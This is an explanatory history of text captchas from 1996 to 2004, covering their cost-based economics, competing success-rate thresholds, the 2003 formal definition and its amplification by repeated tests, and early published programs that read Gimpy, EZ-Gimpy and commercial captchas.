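# How machines overtook people at reading captchas, and what this shows about barriers that rely on cost

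## What a captcha is and when it counts as broken

A captcha is an automatic test that most people should pass and computer programs should fail. Websites use captchas to reserve services such as sign-up forms and ticket sales for people. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". In the early 2000s, researchers also used the term "human interaction proof", or HIP. For many years the usual kind was the text captcha, an image of distorted letters or digits that the user has to type. The first text captchas date from the late 1990s, a few years before computer scientists formally defined captchas.

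Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues found in *Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition* (2005) that a neural network, a program that learns from examples, identified single distorted characters at least as well as people did. Websites still kept using text captchas for more than a decade. A captcha can be useful even if programs can pass it, as long as passing costs an abuser more than the abuse brings in, and the history of captchas is largely about how that cost fell.

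### The abuse captchas were meant to stop

The best-known use of captchas was against junk e-mail. Providers of free e-mail faced programs that signed up for thousands of accounts every minute. Goodman and Rounthwaite (2004), in *Stopping Outgoing Spam*, explained why spammers wanted accounts at Hotmail or Yahoo when they could send mail from their own machines. Many mail systems refused all mail from addresses with a record of spam, but they could hardly refuse everything from a large provider. Sending through a provider also made the spammer harder to trace. And the provider would copy one message to a long list of recipients, which multiplied the spammer's bandwidth for free.

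Online polls had a similar weakness. In November 1999 the technology news site Slashdot asked its readers to name the best graduate school in computer science. The site recorded voters' network addresses to stop people from voting twice. Students at Carnegie Mellon University wrote a program that got around this and voted for their school thousands of times, and students at MIT responded with their own program. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while every other school had fewer than 1,000.

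Ticket resale offered much more money. Sellers limited how many seats one customer could buy, and used captchas to keep out programs that bought in bulk. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Indicted in $25 Million Scheme Defrauding and Hacking Ticketmaster* (2010), prosecutors alleged that one company had made more than $25 million by reselling over 1.5 million tickets, using programs that answered the captchas faster than any person could. For a single Bruce Springsteen concert in July 2008, the company allegedly bought nearly half of the 440 floor tickets on public sale.

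In *Using Machine Learning to Break Visual Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*, Chellapilla and Simard collected the tests in use in 2004. Until August of that year, someone opening a Yahoo mail account had to type a common English word printed over a coloured background, sometimes with a mesh of lines on top. Yahoo then switched to black-and-white strings of letters and digits with lines and arcs through them. Google's test for Gmail showed a made-up but pronounceable word, bent along a curve so that neighbouring letters often touched. Ticketmaster drew criss-crossing lines over a similar made-up word. Most answers were five to seven characters long.

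### How a program reads the image

A program that answers captchas, called a solver, has two tasks on such an image. The first is segmentation, which means finding where each character is and what order they come in. The second is recognition, which means identifying each character once the solver has located it. Touching letters and stray arcs make segmentation hard, because an arc can look like part of a letter or a whole one. Recognition is hard when the characters are stretched, tilted or bent.

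Optical character recognition (OCR) software turns a picture of text into typed characters. The commercial OCR programs of the time were built for clean scans of printed pages, and Chellapilla and colleagues noted that bent letters and clutter quickly defeated them. Captcha designers aimed their distortions at these programs, which left captchas vulnerable to anyone who trained a new program on the distorted letters.

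The tool for this was the convolutional neural network, an image-sorting program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. In training, the program receives images labelled with the right answers and adjusts its numbers in small steps until its answers match the labels. "Convolutional" means that the network checks every position in the image for the same small patterns, such as edges or corners, so it can usually still recognise a letter that has shifted by a few pixels. Chellapilla and Simard trained a separate network for each type of captcha, using 1,600 examples of that type that people had labelled by hand.

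The success rate of a person or a program is the share of whole tests they get right, not the share of single characters. A two-step solver first segments the image, which means locating each character, and then recognizes the characters one by one. Its success rate is the rate of correct segmentation multiplied by the recognition rate once for every character. If a solver segments half of all images correctly and then recognizes each character correctly 90 percent of the time, its success rate on six-character tests is 0.5 × 0.9⁶, or about 27 percent.

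### Impossible or expensive

Designers have made two claims for captchas. The stronger, which a single working solver would refute, is that no existing program can pass. As late as 2008, *reCAPTCHA*, by von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, described deciphering distorted characters as a task that computers could not yet perform.

The weaker claim is that captchas are too expensive for computers to solve profitably. *Designing Human Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPS)* (Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues, 2005), from the Microsoft group that also ran the single-character experiments, puts this most clearly. It calls captchas challenges that are "too hard to be economically solved by computers". On this view, a captcha works if computing the answers or developing the solver costs so much that abuse is unprofitable. To tell whether a solver that sometimes passes refutes this claim, one has to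 know what each pass costs.

Cost per pass is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. If an attempt costs one cent and one attempt in four succeeds, a pass costs four cents. Failed attempts matter to the operator of a solver only because they raise this cost, so a low success rate offers little protection when attempts are nearly free. A program that fails a captcha can request another image, whereas a person who fails loses time and patience and may give up on the service.

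### Why one success in 10,000

Chellapilla and Simard proposed a working standard that took this asymmetry into account. People should pass a captcha more than 80 percent of the time, and a program with reasonable resources should pass less than 0.01 percent of the time, or once in 10,000 attempts. In *Building Segmentation Based Human-Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)* (2005), Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues raised the target for people to about 90 percent and kept the same limit for programs. They warned that a test that people pass 90 percent of the time and programs only 1 percent may still be too weak.

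The figure for people is based on convenience, since every failure means another try. The figure for programs comes from a comparison with hired labour. An abuser can always pay people to type the answers, and no distortion that ordinary users can read will stop those workers. A solver becomes worth using when it costs less than they do. Let *a* be the cost of one automatic attempt, *s* the solver's success rate and *h* the price of a correct answer from a hired person. The solver's cost per correct answer is *a*/*s*, which is less than *h* whenever *s* is greater than the critical success rate, *a*/*h*.

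For example, if an answer from a hired person costs 0.1 cent and an automatic attempt costs 0.00001 cent, the attempt costs 1/10,000 as much as the answer.

| Success rate of the solver | Attempts per pass | Cost per pass | Compared with a hired answer at 0.1 cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.1 cent | the same |
| 1% | 100 | 0.001 cent | 100 times cheaper |
| 5% | 20 | 0.0002 cent | 500 times cheaper |
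| 50% | 2 | 0.00002 cent | 5,000 times cheaper |

A solver that fails 19 tests out of 20 is still 500 times cheaper than a hired person, so a program can break a captcha that it usually fails. Attackers seem to have little reason to perfect a solver. In the table, raising the success rate from 0.01 to 5 percent saves almost the whole tenth of a cent, and raising it from 5 to 50 percent saves less than a five-thousandth of a cent more. Chellapilla and Simard said they wanted an efficient solver that did much better than 0.01 percent, not one that could solve every test of a given type.

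This calculation leaves out the one-off cost of writing the solver, which can matter a lot. At the prices above, a 5 percent solver saves just under 0.1 cent per pass compared with hired people, so if it costs $5,000 to develop, it needs about five million passes to recover that. This could be worthwhile for attacking a large e-mail provider, but not a small forum that designed its own test.

Under this standard, a person also needs far higher accuracy on each character to pass reliably than a program needs to break the captcha. If a test has eight characters in known positions and errors on each character are independent, a person has to name each character correctly 98.7 percent of the time to pass 90 percent of the time. A program needs only about 32 percent accuracy per character to pass once in 10,000 attempts. The designer therefore has to find images in which people almost never misread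 a character but programs misread more than two out of three.

People can meet their side of the standard on a well-made test. Von Ahn and colleagues ran a captcha service that showed words from scanned books, and its users passed 96.1 percent of the time over more than a billion responses. Even so, captchas take considerable effort. In a separate trial, 1,000 users took an average of 13.5 seconds to complete an ordinary seven-letter captcha, and the same researchers estimated that people around the world typed more than 100 million captchas a day. Making the image harder adds to that effort. Chellapilla and colleagues pointed out that computers get faster and vision research advances, while people are unlikely to become better readers in the same period.

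The critical success rate of 1 in 10,000 can change because it depends on the price of computing and on wages. If computing becomes ten times cheaper and wages stay the same, the rate falls to 1 in 100,000. A captcha can therefore become broken even if nobody improves the solver.

### Whether a sound captcha deters anyone

Even if no program can pass a captcha, an attacker can pay a person to solve it. Goodman and Rounthwaite estimated what this would cost a spammer. One of them could solve eight captchas a minute, or 480 an hour, so at a rough American wage of $10 an hour each answer cost about 2 cents. (Labour in poorer countries would cost less, and a market in paid answers did develop.) They estimated that about one spam message in 1,000 drew a complaint, and assumed that the provider closed the account at the first complaint. An account then lasted for about 1,000 messages on average,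 so the captcha added 0.002 cent to the cost of each message. Reported costs and earnings in the spam business ranged from about 0.0025 to 0.05 cent per message, so even a spammer at the bottom of that range might make a profit.

They proposed making new users solve a captcha for every 100 messages, up to a maximum of ten captchas. This would raise the spammer's cost sixfold, to about 0.012 cent per message, which is still less than the better-paid spammers earned per message. The captchas would stop after the first thousand messages, so ordinary users would notice little. The scheme depends on the captcha being hard for programs to solve. With a program that solves 5 percent of the captchas it tries, at the illustrative price above, passing ten captchas would cost 0.002 cent in total, and the cost per message would be close to zero.

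The same price hardly deters ticket resellers. If the figures in the 2010 indictment are right, each resold ticket brought in about $17, while the captcha added 2 cents to the cost of a purchase. The captcha can still slow resellers down, because the people they hire to solve it type no faster than other customers, and speed matters in a sale that lasts minutes.

A captcha is broken, in the economic sense, when a program passes it more cheaply than a hired person does. It fails to deter abuse when the cheaper option costs less than a pass is worth to the abuser. As the spam example shows, a captcha can fail to deter abuse even when it isn't broken. Conversely, a broken captcha may protect a blog's comment page for years because nobody would earn back the cost of writing the solver.

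### Other thresholds

Researchers have used different cut-offs. Von Ahn and colleagues called a captcha broken if a computer passes even 5 percent of the time, since programs can easily try again. In the same note, they gave a pass rate of 1 in 10,000 as the usual convention. They argued that a program that has to download 10,000 images for one pass uses a lot of bandwidth and draws attention to its network address. This argument does not depend on hired labour, but it assumes that the website watches for such traffic.

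In *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses* (2011), Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell thought the 0.01 percent standard too ambitious, because random guesses can succeed, and set the threshold at 1 percent instead. Their objection is fair for some designs. Yahoo's early captcha used only about 600 words, so a program that picked one at random would pass about once in 600 attempts, over sixteen times as often as the 0.01 percent standard allowed. The objection doesn't apply to a captcha with seven characters chosen at random from 36 letters and digits, because a random guess would succeed only about once in 78 billion attempts.

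The 1 percent threshold is easier to test, however. Bursztein and colleagues wanted solvers tested on at least 1,000 captchas that had not been used in training, so that a solver at the threshold would have at least ten successes and one easy image could not decide the result. A researcher would need 100,000 labelled images to show a rate of 0.01 percent with equal confidence. Bursztein and colleagues also allowed for solvers that skip captchas when their confidence is low, which is a sensible tactic where a site limits the number of tries. They reported coverage, the share of captchas that the solver attempts, and precision, the share of its attempts that are right. A solver that attempts 20 captchas out of 100 and gets 5 right has a coverage of 20 percent and a precision of 25 percent, although it has solved only 5 percent of the total.

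In *CAPTCHAs* (2010), Baecher, Fischlin and colleagues argued that whether a captcha is secure depends heavily on the application, because advertising in a blog's comments does less harm than a break-in to an e-mail account. As a rule of thumb, they adopted the 5 percent figure, which they read as the highest success rate a program may achieve. That reading is looser than the original note supports, since the note also gives a figure of 1 in 10,000. Their rule explicitly excludes attacks in which people type the answers, so a captcha can satisfy it even while spammers open as many accounts as they are willing to pay typists for.

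## 1996 to 2003: from a search engine's filter to a formal definition

The earliest known proposal for a captcha is *Verification of a human in the loop*, an unpublished manuscript by the computer scientist Moni Naor. *Hardness Amplification of Weakly Verifiable Puzzles* (Canetti, Halevi and Steiner, 2005) dates it to 1996, while other authors give 1997. Naor borrowed the idea from the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950. In that test, a human judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Naor suggested that a web service could similarly check for a human before handling a request, by posing a problem that people find easy but that the best known programs fail a noticeable share of the time.

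*A History of Human Interaction Proofs* lists Naor's candidate problems, which included clicking on the eye of an animal in a picture, understanding speech and working out what "it" refers to in a short text. Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues noted in *CAPTCHA* (2003) that Naor's manuscript contained many of the ideas behind later captchas, but no finished test or formal definition.

### AltaVista's filter

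The first captcha in practical use protected a search engine. AltaVista let website owners submit the addresses of pages it had missed, and some owners wrote programs that submitted pages in bulk to push their sites up the rankings. In 1997 Andrei Broder and colleagues at Digital Equipment Corporation, AltaVista's owner, designed a test to stop these programs. The company had tried a simpler test in 1996, on a website that polled visitors about the American primary elections. Visitors had to click on an American flag, placed at random on the screen, before they could give an opinion.

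The patent on AltaVista's filter, *Method for selectively restricting access to computer systems* (Lillibridge, Abadi and colleagues, 2001), describes a server that picked a string of random characters and drew them in varying fonts and sizes over a confusing background, such as a maze. The characters sometimes partly overlapped or followed a curved path. The user had to type the string within a time limit.

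The server could check an answer without storing the right one. It combined the right answer, the time, the user's request and a secret key into a hash, a code from which nobody can practically recover the inputs. It sent the hash with the image, and the user's browser returned the hash with the typed answer. The server then computed the hash again, using the typed answer, and accepted the request if the two hashes matched.

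Lillibridge and colleagues expected a program to need a substantial amount of time to solve the test, if it could solve it at all. The string's necessary length depended on the speed of available computers, and they thought eight characters and a five-minute limit would be enough for the time being. People could still submit pages one at a time, so the inventors hoped only to reduce the abuse to a "manageable trickle". The patent's first claim covers only programs that work "unaided" by a human being, which leaves out hired typists. AltaVista's filter was therefore a cost-based barrier, a defence that makes misuse expensive without making it impossible.

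The filter seems to have worked. In January 2002 Broder told Baird and Popat that it had been running for over a year and had cut spam submissions by more than 95 percent, according to their paper *Human Interactive Proofs and Document Image Analysis* (2002). This was the company's own figure, and it is weak evidence of how hard the images were for software to read. The filter's designers had aimed to defeat only off-the-shelf character recognition software. When Carnegie Mellon researchers showed several captchas to the computer vision specialist Jitendra Malik, he judged AltaVista's the easiest to break, according to Robinson's *Can Hard AI Problems Foil Internet Interlopers?* (2002). Presumably most spammers gave up because a better search ranking was not worth the trouble of writing a new program.

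### A rival application

A second group had the same idea at about the same time. Eran Reshef, Gili Raanan and Eilon Solan were working on a web application firewall, a filter that blocks harmful requests to a website. Their patent application, *Method and system for discriminating a human action from a computerized action*, is based on a provisional application dated December 11, 1997, four months before Broder's group at AltaVista filed on April 13, 1998. In *Protecting Websites with Reading-Based CAPTCHAs*, Baird and Luk still credited Broder's group with the first captcha, which is reasonable if a working system counts for more than a filing date.

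Reshef, Raanan and Solan were mainly worried about programs that guess passwords. A six-digit PIN has a million possible values, so a program making 1,000 attempts a second can find it within about 17 minutes. If every attempt also requires reading a new set of distorted letters, the program can no longer try every PIN without human help. The three put its chance of getting six letters right at 1 in 26⁶, or about 1 in 309 million. That figure holds only if the program guesses at random, not if it can read even some of the letters. They also proposed spoken challenges, and pictures such as a distorted giraffe for the user to name.

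### Yahoo's chat rooms and the Carnegie Mellon tests

In September 2000 Udi Manber, the chief scientist of Yahoo, described a new problem to computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University. Programs were joining Yahoo's chat rooms and posing as people to advertise products or collect personal information. Manuel Blum, a cryptographer, took up the problem with the students Luis von Ahn and John Langford. They didn't know about AltaVista's filter. They wanted a test that a computer could generate and grade and that nearly everyone could pass quickly. They also wanted programs to keep failing it for many years, even if the programmers knew exactly how it worked.

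Their best-known test, Gimpy, showed seven distorted and overlapping words from a dictionary of 850, and the user had to type any three of them. Manber feared this would drive away too many new customers, so Yahoo adopted a version called EZ-Gimpy, which showed a single word on a cluttered background. The group's other tests used sounds, photographs and abstract patterns.

Blum also asked two specialists in character recognition, Henry Baird and Richard Fateman, whether badly printed text could keep programs out. Together with Allison Coates they built Pessimal Print (2001), which imitates the blur, speckle and broken letters of poor printing and scanning. They tried it on ten graduate students and three commercial recognition programs. Baird and Popat reported that at some settings the students could always read the word and the programs never could. A program written for these images might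 have done better than the commercial ones. Pessimal Print drew on only 70 words, so a program that couldn't read at all would still pass once in 70 attempts by guessing.

The effect at Yahoo was much less clear than at AltaVista. Manber told Robinson that account abuse had continued to increase. Manber couldn't tell whether programs were solving the captchas or getting around them, but some companies appeared to have people opening accounts for hours a day. Manber thought Yahoo's real difficulty was recognizing when many accounts came from the same person, and no captcha can do that.

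### The definition of 2003

In the spring of 2002 Blum said the group had decided against defining a "hard AI problem" precisely, but a year later von Ahn and colleagues published a definition. They wanted to give captchas a foundation like that of cryptography. Cryptographers can seldom prove outright that a code is safe. Instead, they assume that some mathematical problem, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number, is hard, and then prove that anyone who breaks the code could also solve that problem. Von Ahn and colleagues replaced the mathematical problem with one from artificial intelligence.

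They first defined what people must be able to do. A test is (α, β)-human executable if at least a proportion α of people have a success rate above β. For example, if 95 percent of people can pass a test more than 90 percent of the time, the test is (0.95, 0.9)-human executable. Only an experiment can show whether a test meets this definition, and the result may vary between groups. Colour-blind people, for instance, may do badly on a test that involves colours.

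The paper defines an AI problem as a set of instances, a probability distribution that determines how often each instance comes up, and a function that gives the right answers. For a text captcha, the instances are all the distorted images that the website can produce, and the function gives the word in each image. At least some people must be able to solve the problem, with no limit on how long they take.

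A program solves the problem to the degree (δ, τ) if it answers correctly with probability at least δ and always finishes within time τ. The problem is (δ, τ)-hard if no current program does this and AI researchers agree that such a program would be hard to find.

An (α, β, η)-captcha is then a test with two properties:

- It is (α, β)-human executable.
- There is a (δ, τ)-hard AI problem that anyone with a program whose success rate on the test exceeds η could use that program to solve.

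Using the program here means that there is a second program that calls the solver and thereby answers the AI problem with probability at least δ within time τ, including the solver's running time. Cryptographers call this construction a reduction.

For example, a website test that shows one distorted word is a (0.95, 0.9, 0.2)-captcha if 95 percent of people read such words correctly more than 90 percent of the time, and if researchers agree that it would be hard to write a program that reads 20 percent of them within a second. The reduction is trivial in this case, because a program that passes the test more than 20 percent of the time already solves the AI problem.

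The proof therefore adds little for ordinary text captchas. It shows, unsurprisingly, that a program that passes the test can read this type of image, but not that it can read any other type. Von Ahn and colleagues acknowledged that they had no such proof for Yahoo's captcha.

### A reduction that takes some work

The 2003 paper also contains a test called Matcha, for which the reduction is less obvious. The user sees an image from a public collection next to a distorted image, and must say whether the second is a distorted copy of the first. A coin toss decides whether the two match. A wrong answer fails the user, a correct "yes" passes, and a correct "no" leads to another round with new images.

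The related AI problem is to find the original of a distorted image. Someone who has a program that passes Matcha can attack this problem in the following way:

1. Take the distorted image and pair it with each image in the collection in turn.
2. Ask the program about every pair, and keep the images for which it answers "yes".
3. Pick one of these at random, or any image from the collection if there are none.

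If the program's success rate on Matcha is at least η and the collection has *N* images, this method finds the right original with probability at least η / (1 + 2*N*(1 − η)). With 1,000 images and a success rate of 99 percent, this minimum is about 4.7 percent, or 47 times the chance of a random guess. At a success rate of 90 percent it falls to about 0.45 percent, and below two thirds it is worse than guessing. A program that always answers "yes" passes Matcha half the time, so a website would have to repeat the test.

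The reduction for Matcha is informative only about programs that pass most of the time, and a spammer would be content with much less.

### Only the random choices are secret

The definition allows an attacker to know everything about how the test works except the random choices the computer makes for each user. The word "Public" in the full name refers to this rule. *Telling Humans and Computers Apart Automatically* (von Ahn, Blum and Langford, 2004) explained it with Pix, a test that showed six pictures of the same kind of object, such as a horse, and asked what they had in common. Pix took its pictures from a labelled database. Since the database has to be public, a program could look up the pictures and copy the label. The researchers therefore had the computer distort each picture at random before showing it.

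Blum gave Robinson two reasons for the rule. If the test depended on a secret database, an attacker could defeat it by breaking into the computer that held the database. Even without a break-in, each solved test would reveal a little of the database's contents. A test that depends on secret data may keep programs out for a while, but defeating it requires no progress in AI, so the reduction fails.

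### Hard by agreement

Nobody can prove that a program will never pass a test that people pass. Von Ahn and colleagues pointed out that, on a mechanistic view, the human brain is itself a program that passes. They therefore had to define "hard" by consensus among the people working on a problem. They compared this to cryptographers' agreement that nobody can factor a 1,024-bit number in a reasonable time, which is also an assumption about current methods.

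They thought that relying on hard AI problems might be more reasonable than relying on factoring, since someone might build a quantum computer, which could factor such numbers. But they conceded that it was more questionable than relying on P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have no quick solution even though their answers are quick to check, because many AI researchers expected every hard AI problem to be solved eventually. Blum expected this too, and saw no intellectual task that people could do and computers never would. Baird and Popat reviewed four decades of work on character recognition and concluded that the gap between human and machine reading was wide and closing only slowly.

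Expert consensus about which problems are hard can also be out of date, because it covers only the programs researchers know about, and spammers have no reason to publish theirs. An unchanged test may also stop being a captcha under the definition because someone has written a better program.

Von Ahn and colleagues thought that websites could tolerate this because they could replace a broken test. A captcha only has to hold for the short time that the user has to answer, whereas an encrypted message may have to stay secret for decades, despite any attacks discovered in that time. A program written a year later can't pass a captcha that has already expired, and by then the website can use a different problem. Malik partly supported this view in 2002. He thought that a research project could probably produce a dedicated program for each existing test, but that even a simple change to a test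 would make its program useless.

This plan requires a supply of new problems that are easy for people and hard for programs, and a computer must be able to produce endless examples of each problem together with the answers. Von Ahn and colleagues had no captcha based on understanding written text, because programs were about as good at understanding text as at producing it. A computer that could write suitable questions could probably answer them too. Logic puzzles raised a similar difficulty. That left mainly tests of sight and hearing, so people who could neither see nor hear well had no test they could take.

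"We want people to break our Captchas," von Ahn told Robinson, explaining that doing so would require good AI. The 2003 paper predicted a "win-win situation" in which either a captcha stays unbroken and websites can tell people from programs, or someone breaks it and solves a useful AI problem. For example, programs that read distorted text could help digitize libraries, and programs that pick out speech from noise could improve hearing aids.

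Von Ahn and colleagues also worked out a less obvious use, sending hidden messages. Suppose someone checks every picture two people exchange and alters it slightly to destroy any concealed data. The sender can still choose ordinary pictures whose subjects, combined with a secret key, spell out the message. A program that recognizes the subjects despite the alterations can then recover the message.

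A captcha can also be beaten in ways that the prediction's two outcomes don't cover. Hired people can solve it, in which case the website loses and AI gains nothing. Or a program can exploit some peculiarity of one website's images and be useless elsewhere. The researchers saw this second danger and urged anyone attacking a captcha to look for more general methods. Whether their prediction came true depends largely on the methods attackers used over the next fifteen years.

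### Repeating the test

Encryption has an adjustable setting, which cryptographers call a security parameter, that captchas lack. If someone learns to factor numbers of 1,024 bits, users can switch to 2,048 bits, which makes the attacker's task enormously harder and slows the user only a little. A captcha's designer can add distortion, but this also makes the image harder for people to read, and no one can calculate how much harder it becomes for programs. As a rough substitute, von Ahn and colleagues proposed giving the user several tests in a row.

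This works well against poor programs. Suppose people pass a single test 96 percent of the time, about the rate in the later service that used scanned books, and the best program passes 5 percent of the time. If the website requires three passes in a row, the program succeeds with probability 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, and people succeed with probability 0.96³, or 88 percent. A fourth test would lower the program's chance to 1 in 160,000, well below the standard of 1 in 10,000, and people's chance to 85 percent.

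A program that passes half the time is much harder to keep out. It would still pass 13 tests in a row once in every 8,192 attempts, so the website needs 14 tests to reach the standard. Only 56 percent of people would pass all 14. At 13 seconds each, the tests would take about three minutes.

The website can be more lenient and allow a few mistakes. In the 2003 scheme, users take *m* tests and have to pass more than *k* of them, and the designer chooses both numbers. Some possible rules against a program that passes half the time are:

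| Passes required | Program's chance | People who succeed | Time at 13 seconds per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 of 14 | 1 in 16,384 | 56% | 3.0 minutes |
| 17 of 18 | about 1 in 13,800 | 84% | 3.9 minutes |
| 20 of 22 | about 1 in 16,500 | 94% | 4.8 minutes |

Almost everyone can pass under the last rule, but it takes them nearly five minutes. The table also assumes that everyone reads equally well. Someone who passes single tests 80 percent of the time would pass under the last rule only 15 percent of the time. The formal result doesn't cover such people, because it guarantees a high success rate only for the share α of the population who did well on the single test.

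Von Ahn and colleagues stated that repetition can amplify any gap, however small, provided that people do better than programs on a single test. For any small probability ε, the designer can choose the number of tests and the pass mark so that people fail, and programs pass, with probability at most ε. The number of tests needed is at most proportional to

ln(1/ε) / (β − η)²

where β is the success rate of people and η that of programs. Because the gap is squared, halving it can require four times as many tests. If programs pass 90 percent of the time and people 96 percent, a website could set 500 tests and allow 26 mistakes. More than nine people in ten would then succeed and fewer than one program in 10,000, but the whole procedure would take almost two hours.

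Showing all the images at once would reduce waiting, but it complicates the proof because a program can then use the other images when answering each one. In *Chernoff-type Direct Product Theorems*, Impagliazzo, Jaiswal and Kabanets (2008) were the first to prove that a pass mark between the two success rates still widens the gap. They too assumed that legitimate users do better than attackers on each test.

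### When programs do better than people

This assumption had already failed by 2003 for Bongo, one of Carnegie Mellon's own tests. Bongo showed users two groups of simple drawings that differed in some respect, such as thick and thin lines, and asked which group a new drawing belonged to. The puzzles came from a book by the Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard. After years of work, the researcher Harry Foundalis had written a program that solved them quickly, and von Ahn and colleagues noted that programs now did better than people on such problems.

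Repetition then favours the program. Suppose people pass a single test 96 percent of the time and a program passes 99 percent of the time. If a website requires 14 passes out of 14, people succeed 56 percent of the time and the program 87 percent, so the program's lead grows from 3 percentage points to about 30. Under a more lenient rule of 20 passes out of 22, people succeed 94 percent of the time and the program 99.9 percent.

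No other pass mark helps. A person who passes 96% of tests and a program that passes 99% can be modelled by drawing a random number from 1 to 100 for each test. The person passes if the number is 96 or lower, and the program passes if it is 99 or lower. The program then passes every test that the person passes, so its total is never lower and it reaches any pass mark at least as often.

A website could instead reject users whose scores are too good, but a program can get around this by giving wrong answers on purpose. If the program in this example deliberately fails about 3 percent of the tests, its success rate drops to 96 percent and its scores follow the same pattern as a person's, so no rule that only counts right answers can tell them apart. A person who reads 96 percent of the images correctly, however, cannot simply decide to read 99 percent.

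## 2003 and 2004: the first programs that read the tests

By September 2002 Jitendra Malik and his doctoral student Greg Mori, at the University of California, Berkeley, had written programs that could pass two of Carnegie Mellon's captchas. In their first results, which Robinson (2002) reported in *Up to the Challenge*, the programs passed EZ-Gimpy, the one-word test that Yahoo used, more than 80 percent of the time. They passed the harder Gimpy, which had overlapping words, about 20 percent of the time.

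Henry Baird and Monica Chew had already modified a character recognition program so that it read about 20 percent of Yahoo's images. Their program always succeeded on the same images, so Yahoo could have stopped it by leaving those out. Mori and Malik's program worked from randomly chosen points and could solve different images on each run, so this fix would not have worked against it. Manuel Blum of Carnegie Mellon told Robinson he was grateful. Udi Manber of Yahoo said that as an academic he found the result nice, but "with my Yahoo hat on, there's more work to be done". Yahoo kept EZ-Gimpy until August 2004, almost two years later.

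### Reading by shape

Commercial recognition programs had to work far faster than a person reads. Malik argued that text recognition could become much more powerful without that requirement. He and Mori used a slower technique, which he had developed with Serge Belongie to find known objects in cluttered pictures.

The program finds the edges in an image and picks sample points on them. For each point, it records roughly how many other edge points lie in each direction and at each distance, with finer divisions close to the point. This record is called a shape context. The top of a "t" has a similar shape context in most images of the letter, even slightly bent ones, so the program can look for points in the captcha that resemble points on a clean model letter.

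Mori and Malik, in *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter* (2003), described two methods. The first looks for letters and then for words:

1. Compare points in the image with about 2,600 stored points from the 26 letters, and list the places where each letter might be.
2. Link letters that could follow one another from left to right, and keep only the chains that spell a word in the test's dictionary.
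3. Bend the model letters of each remaining word to fit the image, and choose the word that needs the least bending and matches best.

In the second step, the program relied heavily on the dictionary to narrow down the candidate letters from the first. According to Mori's web page *High Level Description*, the first step usually produced three to five candidates for every real letter. In an image of the word "profit", for example, the edge between the "p" and the "r" looked a little like a "u". A six-letter word with four candidates per letter has 24 candidates, and there are 134,596 ways to choose six of them. EZ-Gimpy used only 561 words, and the program could discard a word as soon as one of its three-letter sequences was missing from the image. In the "profit" example, only "profit" and "roll" remained, and "profit" matched better.

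Mori and Malik generated 200 test images with the code Carnegie Mellon had published. They used nine to adjust the program and tested it on the other 191. The first method found the right word in 158 of them, or 83 percent.

Their second method, which compares whole words, found the right word in 176 of the same 191 images, or 92 percent. They had developed it for Gimpy, which printed ten words, some repeated, in overlapping pairs. Single letters in these images were often unreadable, even to people. But the first or last two letters of a word often remained clear, and few of the 411 words in this version's dictionary shared them. The program used these letters to make a short list of possible words, guessed one word of a pair, removed its edges from the image and searched what was left for the other word.

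The program named three correct words in 8 of 24 Gimpy images, or 33 percent. With so few images, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16 to 55 percent, but even 16 percent is 1,600 times the limit of one success in 10,000. If an image shows seven different words out of 411, three random guesses are all correct about once in 330,000 attempts.

Von Ahn and colleagues had predicted that anyone who broke a captcha would solve a useful AI problem. These programs only partly fit the prediction, because their main technique already existed. The captchas gave researchers a hard test of it, with as many images as they wanted and a known answer for each. In *Breaking a Visual CAPTCHA*, Mori and Malik compared assembling letters into a word with assembling hands, feet and faces into a person. They were attempting the second task with the same general approach, and said Gimpy's clutter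 had helped them understand object recognition.

### With and without a dictionary

Other groups soon read the same test using different methods. In *Shape Context and Chamfer Matching in Cluttered Scenes*, Thayananthan, Stenger and colleagues (2003) were mainly interested in finding hands in pictures. They found that clutter easily disrupted matching with shape contexts, and that an older technique, chamfer matching, worked better. Chamfer matching places a model outline on the image and measures how far the outline lies from the nearest edges. They also applied their methods to EZ-Gimpy, and later researchers gave their success rate as 93 percent.

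In *Distortion Estimation Techniques in Solving Visual CAPTCHAs* (2004), Moy, Jones and colleagues raised this to 99 percent on 1,000 test images. Their program held a clean picture of every word in the dictionary. For each word, it located the word's three most distinctive spots in the captcha, laid 24 small overlapping patches of the word around them, and turned and stretched each patch to find the best fit. It then chose the word with the best overall fit.

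That approach depends on a short dictionary. The same researchers attacked Gimpy-r, which showed four letters chosen at random from a set of 19. This allowed 130,321 answers, too many to compare one by one, so their program separated the four letters and identified each one. It measured how far the outline of a model letter had to move to match the letter in the image. When the program chose the closest outline for each letter, it got all four right in only 52 percent of the images. The researchers then added rules for the letters it confused, such as looking for the small tail that distinguishes "q" from "g".

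With these rules the program solved 85 percent of the 564 images used to develop it. In a blind test on 736 new images supplied by von Ahn, it solved 576, or 78 percent. Moy and colleagues attributed the drop to tuning the program too closely to the first set. Still, solving 78 percent of whole images means reading about 94 percent of the letters correctly, and the program did so without a dictionary.

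The program for EZ-Gimpy took about 18 seconds per image, more than twice as long as Goodman and Rounthwaite estimated for a spammer's hired typist, but it would still have been cheaper. A $2,000 computer running continuously for three years costs about 8 cents an hour, not counting electricity, so each attempt would cost roughly 0.04 cent, compared with 2 cents for each of the typist's answers. At these assumed prices, a program becomes cheaper than the typist once its success rate exceeds about 2 percent. The program's success rate on EZ-Gimpy was above this limit as well as the stricter limit of 1 in 10,000, which only makes sense for much faster programs.

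### Six commercial tests and one network

Chellapilla and Simard, at Microsoft, wanted a fast method that would work on many captchas with little human effort. In 2004 they tried it on six tests from commercial websites: the old and new versions of Yahoo's, and those of Google, Ticketmaster, Mailblocks (an e-mail service) and Register.com (which sold internet addresses).

They labelled 2,500 images of each test by hand. They used 1,600 to train a neural network, 200 to check it during development, 200 to test it and 500 to test segmentation. A typist who solves eight captchas a minute can type 2,500 answers in just over five hours, so labelling the images for each test took little work.

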